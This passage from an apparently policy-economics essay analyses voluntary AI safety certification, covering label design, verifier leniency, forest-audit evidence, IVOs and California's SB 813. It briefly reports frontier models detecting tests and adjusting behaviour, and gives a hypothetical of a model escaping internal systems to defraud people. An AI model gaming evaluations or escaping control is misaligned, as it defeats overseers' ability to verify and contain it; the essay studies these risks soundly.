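Here f(s) is what a buyer will pay for the improvement, α is a firm's cost per unit of it, and c(n) is each member's share of the cost of running the club. That share falls at first, as more members split the cost of promoting the logo. Later it rises as the club gets crowded, for instance because a large membership is harder to monitor. The last term is the public benefit, which grows with total improvement, ns. All N consumers enjoy it, and β is its weight for each of them.

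If any firm may join, firms join until there is no more gain from joining, which happens when f(s) − αs = c(n). Raising the standard s increases membership as long as buyers will pay more for a small extra improvement than it costs to produce. Membership peaks where the two are equal, at f′(s) = α, and falls if the standard rises further. An open club tends to be too large because each firm that joins ignores the crowding it causes, but it also tends to be too small because buyers ignore the public benefit of what they buy.

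Different sponsors choose different clubs. For illustration, suppose f(s) − αs equals s − s², and the membership fee falls to 0.1 at 40 members and then rises as n/400, where n is the number of members.

| Sponsor | Standard | Members | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group, or a government that can't control entry | 0.67 | 89 | 59 |
| Industry body that can cap membership | 0.50 | 40 | 20 |

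An open club would be largest, with 100 members, at a standard of 0.5. The environmental group sets a stricter standard because it maximises total improvement. A government that maximises welfare makes the same choice if it can't limit, tax or subsidise membership, because new entrants then compete away all the private gains and only the public benefit is left. The industry body maximises profit per member, so it picks the most profitable standard and, if competition law allows, closes the club at the cheapest size. In Fischer and Lyon's model, the industry's laxer label attracts more firms than the environmental group's, but here the industry's club has fewer members because the industry body keeps firms out.

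In this model, a government that can set only the standard would also choose the same standard whatever the size of the public benefit, even if a catastrophe became ten times as harmful. To do better, it must change the reward as well. Van 't Veld and Kotchen show that the ideal entry charge is the crowding cost that a new member imposes minus the public benefit it adds, so when the public benefit is large, the charge becomes a subsidy. With a subsidy, the government can have both a stricter standard and more members. This probably applies to catastrophic risk, where most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyers.

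Up to this point the club detects all cheating. Suppose instead that it catches a cheating member with probability q in each period and expels it for good. Members then comply only if their profit from membership in each period is at least

[(1 − δ)(1 − q)/q] · αs

where δ (delta) is the value that a firm places on a dollar of profit next period, compared with a dollar now. If δ is 0.9 and the club catches half of all cheats, the profit must be at least 10% of the cost of complying. If it catches a tenth of them, the profit must be at least 90% of that cost. Light checking therefore works only when members have a lot to lose, and in an open club new entrants erode exactly that profit.

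The outcome then depends on whether buyers hear about expulsions. If they don't, firms keep joining in order to cheat, buyers expect this, and an open club is credible only with perfect monitoring. If buyers do hear about expulsions, firms stop joining when the club reaches the size at which members would start cheating, because buyers would abandon the label soon after. A sponsor might monitor loosely on purpose, to keep the club small and profitable. A government loses this reason for loose monitoring when the public benefit is large, unless monitoring is very expensive. Expulsion is also a poor deterrent in frontier AI, where a member might cause a catastrophe before anyone expels it.

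### Why a pass mark can inform more than a score

Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that when companies may decline to be graded, publishing only a pass can inform outsiders better than publishing each developer's exact test score. They model a certifier that measures quality perfectly and wants the public's estimates of it to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that certification costs a company 0.4 on the same scale. If certificates show exact scores, a company of quality x ends up with x − 0.4 if it applies. If it is the best company that stays out, outsiders assume its quality is the average for that group, x/2. Only companies above 0.8 gain by applying, so the public learns only that the other 80% stayed out. If certificates show only that a company met a pass mark of 0.5, outsiders put holders at 0.75 and non-holders at 0.25. That difference of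 0.5 is more than the cost, so every company above the mark applies. Companies just above it are willing to join because outsiders can't distinguish them from better ones.

The average squared error in the public's estimates is 0.083 with no certificate, 0.043 with exact scores and 0.021 with the pass mark. The pass mark does better than exact scores here because the cost of applying is high. Below a cost of about 0.31, exact scores do better than a single pass mark. However, Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that publishing everyone's exact score is never the best scheme if applying costs anything.

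Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries and found that only five gave exact grades or had more than a few levels. The five mandatory labels, by contrast, all gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a threshold, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use. The same logic implies that Illinois, where audits are compulsory, has less reason to hide the details than California, where they are optional.

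A certifier's pricing can also be a reason to prefer less precise certificates. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, study a profit-maximising certifier. When its certificates are very precise, it charges a fee so high that only some sellers buy one. A less precise certificate can leave the market better informed, because more sellers buy it and disclose the result.

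But accuracy on average may be the wrong aim for catastrophic risk. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's measure counts an error about an excellent company as heavily as an error of the same size about a dangerous one. A pass mark also doesn't show which members barely passed, and gives developers no reason to exceed the standard. A designer could reasonably accept fewer members to learn exactly how safe the most capable developers are.

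### When outsiders don't know how strict the label is

A certificate tells people less when they don't know how hard it was to get, because they have to guess both how good the company is and how demanding the test was. Harbaugh and colleagues take a case where quality and the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If buyers know the standard, they put a holder's quality at 3/4 on average and a non-holder's at 1/4. If they don't, the estimates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the certificate's value, measured as the gap between the two estimates, falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

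Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join a club that would accept him. When a company with a bad reputation gets a label, buyers conclude that the standard is low. So the label helps least when people wrongly believe a company is bad, even though that company needs it most. An AI developer that had fixed its safety practices after a public failure could meet a strict standard and still get little credit.

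More labels make the problem worse. If buyers can't rank them, a label shows only that the company met the easiest standard. As the number of labels grows, the information in any one of them falls to zero, though reputable companies may still feel obliged to have one. Companies with poor reputations also want the labels that respected companies use, while respected companies want to avoid sharing a label with them. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest promoting a single label that buyers come to expect, even if its exact strictness remains unclear, or at least publishing a clear ranking of the labels.

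When outsiders can't see how strict a standard is, they also can't offer the greater reward that could attract members to a stricter one. For example, while the terms of the federal review framework remained unpublished, outsiders couldn't give a developer more credit for accepting stricter terms.

### Whether AI buyers, insurers and officials can tell

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that buyers can't distinguish careful AI companies from those that merely advertise care. It applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't judge quality discount every seller's claims, so good sellers earn nothing extra for being good. Its clearest figures come from a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital professionals, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. But only 27% felt their own firm had expertise on the subject,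 and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. According to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the survey was part of a wider project on responsible AI by Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute.

The sample is small, and nobody asked these investors to tell a strict certificate from a lax one. Still, if people who assess companies for a living doubt they can judge AI risk, most customers probably can't judge it any better.

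*Closing the AI Trust Gap* also rates ten existing AI standards, laws and tools on whether they give the market a usable signal. A Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label gets the top mark, three others get a middling mark, and six get none. The authors made these ratings themselves, and low ratings help their case for a new certificate. But several of the ten, such as the US government's risk management framework, were never meant as labels for buyers.

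Consumers seem the least likely to notice strictness. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier studies of labels and trust. In one, AI certification labels had no effect. The paper suggests that people in another study may not have known what the label meant. Seals on shopping websites did increase trust, but that doesn't help if a lax seal increases it as much as a strict one.

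Large corporate buyers have more reason to examine a certificate closely. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a company protects its customers' data, which became nearly compulsory once businesses demanded it from their suppliers. A purchasing department can study a standard once and apply it to every supplier. But a business that chooses a supplier with poor data security bears much of the resulting loss itself, whereas the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. Corporate buyers therefore have less reason to check how well a certificate covers catastrophic risk, and may accept whichever one satisfies their lawyers.

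Insurers would bear some of the loss and are used to comparing safeguards. But they normally learn which safeguards work from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They could find out whether certified developers have fewer data leaks, though that would reveal little about rarer and much larger harms.

Officials are in the best position to judge how strict a test is in practice, because they can ask for confidential evidence and compare several developers, but even they may misjudge it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* notes that frontier models are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them and to adjust their behaviour. Suppose that for this reason 40% of careless developers, instead of 10%, passed the strict test in the opening example. The chance that a certificate holder is careful would fall from 90% to 69%, even though the written standard would be unchanged.

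## How strictly the standard is checked when verifiers compete

A scheme's written standard lists what a developer must do to earn a certificate. The enforced standard is the part a developer has to meet because its verifier would notice if it didn't. The enforced standard can become weaker than the written one when several verifiers award the same certificate and each developer chooses and pays its own. A lenient verifier's certificate looks the same as a strict one's and is easier to earn, so a verifier that wants more business has a reason to overlook things.

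In the earlier example, the reward for joining at a standard s is s − s², and developers' unit costs range evenly from 0 to 1. At a written standard of 0.5, fully enforced, half the developers join and total improvement is 0.25. If verifiers enforce only half of what is written and outsiders don't know it, the reward for joining stays the same, but members have to improve by only 0.25, so every developer joins. Sign-ups double, but total improvement is still 0.25. A sponsor that looked only at its rulebook and membership list would wrongly conclude that it had increased participation without giving up any strictness.

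If verifiers relax any further, total improvement falls, because there are no more developers to attract. It also falls if outsiders find out how lax the checks are. They would then pay only what an improvement of 0.25 is worth to them, so a quarter of the developers would leave and total improvement would drop to about 0.19.

### Who chooses a tough verifier

Some companies have a reason to choose a tough verifier. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) consider the owner of an idea, such as a new technical standard, who wants others to adopt it. The owner first picks a certifier, which may sympathise more with owners or care more about the quality users get. The certifier studies the idea and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes to its features or price. Users then decide whether to adopt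 it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the idea, but its endorsement persuades more users.

For example, suppose nobody knows the idea's quality in advance, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If users will adopt anything with an expected quality of at least 0.6, the owner can choose a certifier with a pass mark of 0.2 and have an 80% chance of success. If users insist on 0.9, the owner needs a certifier with a pass mark of 0.8, and the chance of success drops to 20%. Owners of attractive ideas therefore choose friendly certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. Owners of less attractive ideas choose tough ones, because a friendly certifier's approval wouldn't convince users.

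*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* found that bodies setting technical standards tended to have higher-quality standards and require fewer concessions, such as free use of patents, when they were friendlier to technology owners.

By this reasoning, a famous AI developer whose customers already trust it would pick a lenient verifier, and an unknown newcomer would pick a strict one. But an AI model that is attractive to its users may still be dangerous to everyone else, and the most popular models may also be among the most capable. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on the owner's choice of certifier when an idea is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the idea is very attractive. This may not apply to catastrophic risk, because the users in their model decide based on their own gain from adopting the idea, which leaves out most of the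 harm from a catastrophe.

A developer gains nothing by picking a strict verifier if every verifier in the scheme awards the same seal. Printing the verifier's name on the certificate would give developers some reason to choose a strict one, at least when their buyers know the verifiers' reputations.

### When a lax label competes with a strict one

Rival schemes can also compete by writing different standards. Fischer and Lyon point out that the first label in an industry, whether strict or lax, leaves room for a rival of the opposite kind. For example, a coalition of industry groups attacked the LEED standard for green buildings because it restricted certain plastics and forest products. The coalition promoted a weaker standard, Green Globes.

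In Fischer and Lyon's model with two labels, a firm compares the extra reward for the strict label with the extra cost. If H is the strict standard, L the lax one and p the price that buyers pay, a firm takes the strict label when its unit cost is below

(p(H) − p(L)) / (H − L)

A firm with a higher unit cost takes the lax label if its cost is below the single-label cutoff, (p(L) − p(0)) / L, and otherwise takes no label.

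A lax label attracts firms that would never have met the strict standard, but it also draws away some that would have. Fischer and Lyon find that the second effect can outweigh the first, so environmental damage can be worse with both labels than with the strict one alone, even though the labels in their model are perfectly accurate and buyers know what each one means.

The outcome depends on how many firms are in each group. Suppose the reward is again s − s², the strict standard is 0.5 and the lax one is 0.2. Without the lax label, firms with unit costs up to 0.5 take the strict label. When the lax label is available, only firms with costs up to 0.3 take the strict one, and those with costs between 0.3 and 0.8 take the lax one.

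| Unit costs of ten firms | Firms with a label: strict label only | Firms with a label: both labels | Total improvement: strict label only | Total improvement: both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.2, six at 0.4, two at 0.7 | 8 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two at 0.2, two at 0.4, six at 0.7 | 4 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The lax label always increases the number of labelled firms, but it increases total improvement only when most firms would otherwise have had no label. A lax rival to a strict AI scheme would do the most damage if the leading developers had been about to accept the strict terms.

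In the model, making the lax label somewhat stricter draws more firms away from the strict one, because the lax label now offers firms that were undecided between the two more of what they wanted.

Forestry has had this kind of rivalry since the 1990s. In May 2005, campaigners supporting the Forest Stewardship Council called the American timber industry's label "a historic greenwashing effort" in a full-page New York Times advertisement. The industry label hasn't driven out the Council's. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024) cites 2019 figures from UN bodies that put about 10% of the world's forest area under some sustainability label. The Council's label covered about 4%, or nearly 200 million hectares, up from 143 million in about 2012. A growing share of forests also had both labels, so a forest owner doesn't always have to choose. But we can't tell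 from these figures whether the industry label did harm overall, because nobody knows how many of its members would otherwise have met the Council's standard.

### What forest auditors let through

Isman's thesis also measures enforcement within the Council's own scheme. Forest managers who want the Council's certificate choose among competing auditing companies, which all audit forests against the same standard once a year. If the auditor reports a major violation, such as logging more than the forest can sustain, the manager must correct it or lose the certificate. Five or more major violations in one audit lead to suspension. An accreditation body inspects the auditors and can suspend those that are too lenient.

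The data cover 2015 to 2019 and regions with a third of the Council's certificates. Isman extracted the number of major violations from 3,810 audits and obtained 387 fee quotes by surveying forest managers. Each year in her model, auditors set their fees, managers decide whether to seek certification and from which auditor, and the auditors then report some fraction of the violations.

An auditor that reports few violations may be lenient, or its clients may have well-run forests. Isman adjusts for what is known about each forest and uses a statistical correction for hidden differences between the managers who choose each auditor. After these adjustments, the most lenient auditor reported about a third as many violations as the strictest. Auditors reported more than twice as many violations when the accreditation body inspected the audit, which it did for only 3% of audits.

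On average, managers would pay about $4,100 more, or some 40% of a typical fee, for an auditor one standard deviation (a measure of how much auditors typically differ) more lenient than its competitors. But they would also pay about $3,500 to avoid changing auditors, and few ever changed. Managers therefore seem to shop for leniency mostly when a forest first joins.

Isman then used the model to simulate what would happen if the Council suspended its most lenient auditors.

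| Auditors suspended | Change in number of certified forests | Change in total violations reported |
|---|---|---|
| The most lenient | −5.9% | +2.5% |
| The two most lenient | −12.9% | +3.7% |
| The three most lenient | −15.1% | +4.9% |

The right-hand column counts forests that leave the scheme as having no reported violations, since nobody audits them any more. In each case, the stricter audits of the remaining forests add slightly more reported violations than are lost when forests leave.

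Suspending an auditor drives away members partly because managers dislike changing auditors. If the Council could instead make its most lenient auditor as strict as the second most lenient, only 1.2% of forests would leave. But reported violations would rise by just 0.7%, less than under suspension, because many managers whose auditor is suspended move to a much stricter one.

In another simulation, Isman raised the minimum strictness of all auditors directly. Total reported violations peaked at 12% above their starting level when the minimum rose by 160%. When it rose by more than about 250%, so many forests left that the total fell below its starting level. Stricter enforcement therefore has the same drawback as a stricter written standard, but the Council could have enforced its rules considerably more strictly before the losses outweighed the gains.

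These simulations measure quality by the number of violations that auditors report and managers must then correct. They don't measure the state of the forests, and most of the studies of certification and tree loss that Isman reviews found no significant effect. The simulations also assume that buyers pay no more for certified wood after a crackdown. If buyers paid more because the audits were stricter, fewer forests would leave. The margins of error are preliminary because they don't yet account for some of the model's inputs being estimates.

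Another chapter of the thesis, written with co-authors, examines a change in the written standard. From 2014 the Council required certified forests to keep at least 80% of any large, undisturbed areas in their natural state. Russian logging concessions that contained such areas then became less likely than others to obtain or keep a certificate. There were signs that certified concessions preserved more of these areas, but no detectable fall in tree loss within them. The tougher rule evidently deterred the companies whose forests it was meant to protect, and its benefit is uncertain.

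The forest percentages don't apply directly to frontier AI, where a scheme that suspended a lenient verifier might lose no developers, or might lose one that accounts for a large share of the risk.

### How to pay for strict checking

If developers' fees tempt verifiers to be lenient, a government could add its own money to make them strict, though some ways of paying don't work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying in a model where companies race to build a powerful AI system. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. Each company has a private regulator, which can invest in good tests or save the money. Good tests catch an unsafe company some of the time, and poor tests never do. The company sees how good its regulator's tests are before it decides whether to be safe, and it has to slow down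 if the regulator catches it skipping safety work.

Under the first method, a bounty, the government pays regulators for each unsafe company they catch. But a company that knows its regulator has good tests behaves safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. If good tests cost 1, that regulator loses 1, while a regulator with poor tests loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to skipping safety work.

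The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator an amount g. The government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A regulator whose good tests keep companies safe earns g − 1, and one with poor tests ends up with nothing. Investing in good tests is profitable as long as g is more than 1.

Good tests improve matters only when companies would otherwise take risks that society doesn't want. If skipping safety work makes a company 50% faster, this happens when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In the model, society prefers speed at lower risks, and companies are careful without being watched at higher ones. In the main scenario, the best chance of catching an unsafe company is about 60%, with a payment slightly above 1 and a penalty that slows the company to half the speed of a safe one.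 With much larger payments, regulators also hold back companies that society would rather leave alone. But this version counts only the harm to the company that causes the disaster. When disasters do enough harm to other people, as an AI catastrophe would, Bova and colleagues find that larger payments and more effective tests are justified.

In the published version of *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the payments did less good when the number of AI companies was cut from 50 to about ten, and when the payments were combined with bounties. A reputation for catching offenders can also serve as a bounty if it helps verifiers win contracts, but a verifier whose clients all behave well has no offenders to catch and so can't build that reputation.

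The government can take back a verifier's fee only if it finds out what the verifier missed. It may never find out about a weakness that nobody exploits, and taking back a fee, like expelling a member, is little use after a catastrophe. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would themselves need to monitor AI companies.

Bova and colleagues also assume that every company must have a regulator, so their model can't predict how many would join a voluntary scheme, where a developer that expected a strict verifier could stay out. The government may also have to pay more than the cost of good tests, since they expect companies to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably. If leniency brings in an extra 0.5 in fees, the government's payment, g, must be above 1.5.

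### The dispute over independent verification organizations

Supporters of IVOs see competition among verifiers as an advantage. Ball (2025) proposes an opt-in IVO scheme for frontier developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a related idea, "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by licensed private regulators. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of such plans expect competition to push verifiers to keep improving their standards as AI changes.

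How strictly competing verifiers check the standard depends on what wins them business. If buyers or the state reward accurate tests, verifiers have a reason to develop better ones. AI Frontiers objects that under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one.

An article in Fortune (2026) defends IVOs by comparing them with the outside checks on aircraft, new medicines and company accounts. But a government agency approves aircraft and medicines, and the manufacturer can't take its business to another agency. Only the check on company accounts is a close parallel, because companies hire and pay their own auditors.

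The article supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs. Developers could no longer avoid a strict verifier by staying out of the scheme, though they could still look for a lenient one. The government could act against lenient verifiers without losing members. Isman cites research by Duflo and colleagues on compulsory audits, where punishing lenient auditors or assigning auditors at random typically has good effects. The same measures may drive companies away from a voluntary scheme.

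Supporters of IVOs can reply that the state would license verifiers and withdraw approval from lenient ones. But forest auditors already worked under a similar arrangement, and the strictest still reported nearly three times as many violations as the most lenient. The threat of losing approval works only if the licensing body can detect leniency and is willing to act on it. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows at most five IVOs, so closing one would be disruptive, and some developers might leave rather than start again with another verifier. Still, reported violations jumped when forest audits were inspected, which suggests that a licensing body could reduce leniency considerably by inspecting more often.

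The licensing body needs the right incentives too. In a theoretical chapter of her thesis, Isman concludes that this body should not be a profit-maximising company. She also finds that licensing can improve welfare only if it is compulsory or buyers are sophisticated enough to take licensing into account.

Another safeguard is to ban fees that depend on whether the developer passes. This removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but a developer unhappy with the result can still hire another verifier the next year. Because there are so few frontier developers, one client might provide a large part of a verifier's income. A scheme could remove that pressure by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as campaigners have proposed for forest certification. Isman suggests that the Council may be reluctant to do this because the extra cost could drive members away.

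AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier that passes a dangerous developer may lose some of its reputation, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to examine developers carefully, even while competing for their business.

The main doubt is whether insurers could check that developers meet the standard. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, how they govern them, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built the means to verify customers' security and make them improve it. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI in general, though. There are far fewer frontier developers, and an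 insurer could require an inspection before covering one.

For catastrophic risk, however, an insurer's incentives are weaker than they appear. Its losses stop at the policy limit, or at its own bankruptcy. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one, so it has no financial reason to work harder to prevent the larger disaster. A private scheme also can't compel anyone to buy insurance. It could make cover a condition of membership, but that would raise the cost of joining. Insurers would probably still need technical experts to inspect developers, and might hire the same organisations that now hope to become IVOs. Those experts would then work for a company that loses money, up to the policy limit, when they miss something.

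## How legal rewards and threats change who joins

A government that can't compel developers to join a scheme can still make joining more attractive, either by giving members a legal benefit, such as protection from lawsuits, or by putting non-members at a disadvantage. Either approach lets a designer raise the standard without losing members, though it leaves somebody worse off.

### A reward for members or a penalty for outsiders

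Suppose members get a legal benefit worth r on top of what buyers pay them. A developer with unit cost θ then joins if

p(s) − θs + r ≥ p(0)

If members of a scheme with strictness s receive a legal reward worth r, the highest unit cost at which developers benefit from joining rises by r/s. A penalty of r for non-members makes staying out worse by the same amount as the reward makes joining better, so exactly the same developers join as with the reward.

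In the running example, buyers' reward is s − s² and unit costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fixed legal benefit of 0.1 changes the figures as follows.

| Standard (s) | Share that joins, no benefit | Share that joins, benefit of 0.1 | Total improvement, no benefit | Total improvement, benefit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
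| 0.4 | 60% | 85% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Without the benefit, a standard of 0.2 attracts 80% of developers. With it, the designer can raise the standard to 0.43 without losing any of them, which more than doubles total improvement. The standard that produces the most improvement is still 0.5, but 70% of developers accept it rather than 50%.

At a standard of 0.5, five of every seven members that receive the benefit would have joined without it. A penalty avoids this waste because it applies only to the 30% of developers that stay out. But a penalty of 0.25 or more makes every developer join at a standard of 0.5, so the scheme is no longer voluntary in practice.

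Because there are so few frontier developers, a small benefit can matter a great deal if it keeps one large company in the scheme. A developer with a unit cost of 0.6 would normally leave once the standard passed 0.4, but a benefit of 0.05 keeps it in until the standard passes 0.5.

### When the penalty is a law for everyone

Developers often face the threat that the legislature will regulate the whole industry if too few of them join. Economists have studied this kind of threat in pollution control. Miyamoto (2015), in *Why regulators adopt voluntary programs*, builds on two earlier models, each with a single polluter. In Segerson and Miceli's 1998 model, nobody knows whether the law will pass. In Glachant's 2007 model, legislators care about political contributions as well as public welfare, so the polluter can lobby for a lax law.

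The less likely a law is to pass, the weaker the voluntary standard a company will accept. Suppose a law would require a cut of 0.6 and has a 50% chance of passing, and that each unit of improvement costs the same. A company whose only gain from joining is avoiding the law will accept a voluntary standard of at most 0.3, because meeting that standard costs as much as it expects the law to cost. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, it will accept at most 0.06.

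Miyamoto extends the lobbying model to many identical firms. A regulator proposes a voluntary programme with a set cut in emissions, and each firm decides for itself whether to join. If enough firms join, the programme goes ahead and the others don't have to do anything. If too few join, the regulator asks for a law, and the industry's trade association pays legislators to weaken it.

Suppose legislators put a weight of λ (lambda) on contributions and 1 − λ on public welfare. If the firms lobby together, the law requires only 1 − λ times the cut that is best for society. But firms will accept a stricter voluntary programme, up to √(1 − λ) times the best cut, because joining also saves them the cost of lobbying. Miyamoto's formulas give these results for an industry of 100 firms.

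| Weight on contributions (λ) | Cut required by the law | Highest voluntary cut firms accept | Members out of 100 | Total cut under the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 64% | 80% | 91 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 59 | 30% |
| 0.96 | 4% | 20% | 22 | 4.4% |

In every row, the voluntary programme cuts more pollution than the law would have, even though many firms stay out, so a regulator has a reason to prefer it. But when legislators are easy to lobby, the programme is only slightly better than a very weak law. If members gain only by avoiding the law and the cost of fighting it, a weak legal threat produces a weak standard. A designer who wants a stricter standard has to add another reward.

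Each member stays because the programme would end without it. In the middle row, if one of the 59 members left, the regulator would do better to ask for the law, and the firm that left would have to comply with it. Depending on every member also makes the programme fragile. If every firm expects the others to stay out, none has a reason to join, and the law follows. With six firms instead of 100, four would join, and any one of them could end the programme by leaving.

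A small industry may also face a weaker threat because its firms can lobby more easily as a group. When firms decide separately what to contribute, each hopes the others will pay, so their lobbying is weaker. In the formulas, if λ is 0.75, six firms that contribute separately face a law set at two thirds of the best level, but if they act together, the law falls to a quarter of that best level. The leading AI developers are few enough to act together, though they don't always want the same law.

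Avoiding a lobbying battle also benefits only the firms that would have paid for it. Miyamoto shows that if too few firms carry the cost of lobbying, the voluntary programme may do no better than the law, because the other firms save nothing extra by joining. A developer that leaves lobbying to its rivals is therefore harder to recruit.

### Many members or a strict standard

In these examples, one firm's pollution does the same harm whatever the others emit, as with toxic waste from factories far apart. Miyamoto finds that the regulator should then choose the strictest standard that firms will accept, even if membership is low.

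That changes when each firm's emissions do more harm the more other firms emit, as with greenhouse gases. In one of Miyamoto's examples, with 200 firms, members would accept a cut of up to 34%, but only 13% of firms would join at that level. The best programme asks for a 4% cut, and nearly every firm joins. If legislators care a hundred times less about public welfare, the best programme asks for a 1% cut, and only 4% of firms join. Lowering the standard to gain broad membership is therefore worthwhile only when the legal threat behind the scheme is reasonably strong.

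Catastrophic risk from AI is closer to the toxic waste case if developers' risks are small and unconnected. If two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost exactly the sum of their separate risks. This favours strictness over more sign-ups. The toxic waste comparison is a poor guide, however, if one developer's conduct makes the others more or less careful. The model also assumes that firms are identical, so it doesn't address which developers stay out.

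Real programmes have had low participation by number of companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Only 17% took part, and a similar Canadian programme attracted 13%. Miyamoto takes such figures to suggest that the threat of regulation is typically weak. But participation in the American programme was fairly high by share of the problem, which is the measure that matters here. Its members had accounted for 62.5% of the releases and transfers in 1988, the starting year. The agency had first approached the 600 largest polluters and only later another 5,400 companies.

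Miyamoto's model assumes that a successful programme prevents legislation. It sets aside the possibility that legislators act anyway, because they need the regulator's expertise. That assumption is doubtful in American AI policy, where Congress and several states can each pass laws without the others' agreement. A developer that joins one government's scheme may still be regulated by another, so the threat of regulation gives it less reason to join.

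### What happened to California's liability shield

California first proposed a strong legal reward but ended with a weak one. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes the 2025 draft, under which the state attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models against dangers such as cyberattacks and nuclear threats. A certified developer would have had an affirmative defence in civil lawsuits over harm from its AI, meaning a legal ground that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's account of events is true.

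By January 2026 the bill had a different structure. According to the California Senate's floor analysis of that draft, a new state commission would designate the verifiers, now called IVOs, which would certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. The analysis lists no defence for certified developers among the bill's provisions. One passage on court costs still mentions a "rebuttable presumption", apparently left over from an earlier version. (Under such a presumption, a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.)

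The draft's many opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies on behalf of injured people. Its listed supporters were Fathom, which sponsored it, and 21 individuals. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The participation condition would lead one to expect this complaint from companies once a bill keeps the burden of certification but drops the benefit.

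The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no commission and has an existing state agency designate IVOs. The text in GovBuddy makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A court can consider that a developer's audit followed a standard identified under the law and still find the developer liable. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable, so staying out carries no direct penalty.

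The liability shield failed, but the bill passed its last Senate vote on 30 August by 37 to 0. AI Frontiers had reported in August that the bill failed. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

The value of the remaining legal benefit depends on the developer. A careful developer can show a jury evidence of its care, although a court might well have admitted that evidence without the new law. For a careless developer, the benefit may be negative. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that a company that documents its systems' weaknesses gives plaintiffs and regulators a guide to them, and that a known risk left unaddressed can hurt it more in court than one it never acknowledged. An audit could create that kind of record. In the model, this legal risk acts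 like an extra fixed cost of joining that falls mainly on developers with something to hide. It may keep out the companies that most need an audit, though it also makes an audit better evidence of care.

OpenAI supported both SB 813 and a companion bill that creates a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. OpenAI's support doesn't show that it will hire an IVO, because a developer loses little by backing a law it is free to ignore.

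### Stronger and weaker legal incentives elsewhere

The reward that California dropped is central to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposes fully protecting certified developers from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) when customers misuse their models. Verifiers would audit each member once a year.

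The protection does not apply to a developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it leaves other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, in force. It also excludes harm from the developer's own use of a model. Members would therefore be protected in many cases where a customer used a model to build a weapon, but not where the developer lost control of the model. For example, if a model escaped from a company's internal systems and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue.

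Ball adds a collective penalty. If a verifier ignores violations, the state can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection, even those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lenient. It would also make the state reluctant to revoke a licence, since one decision could expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct.

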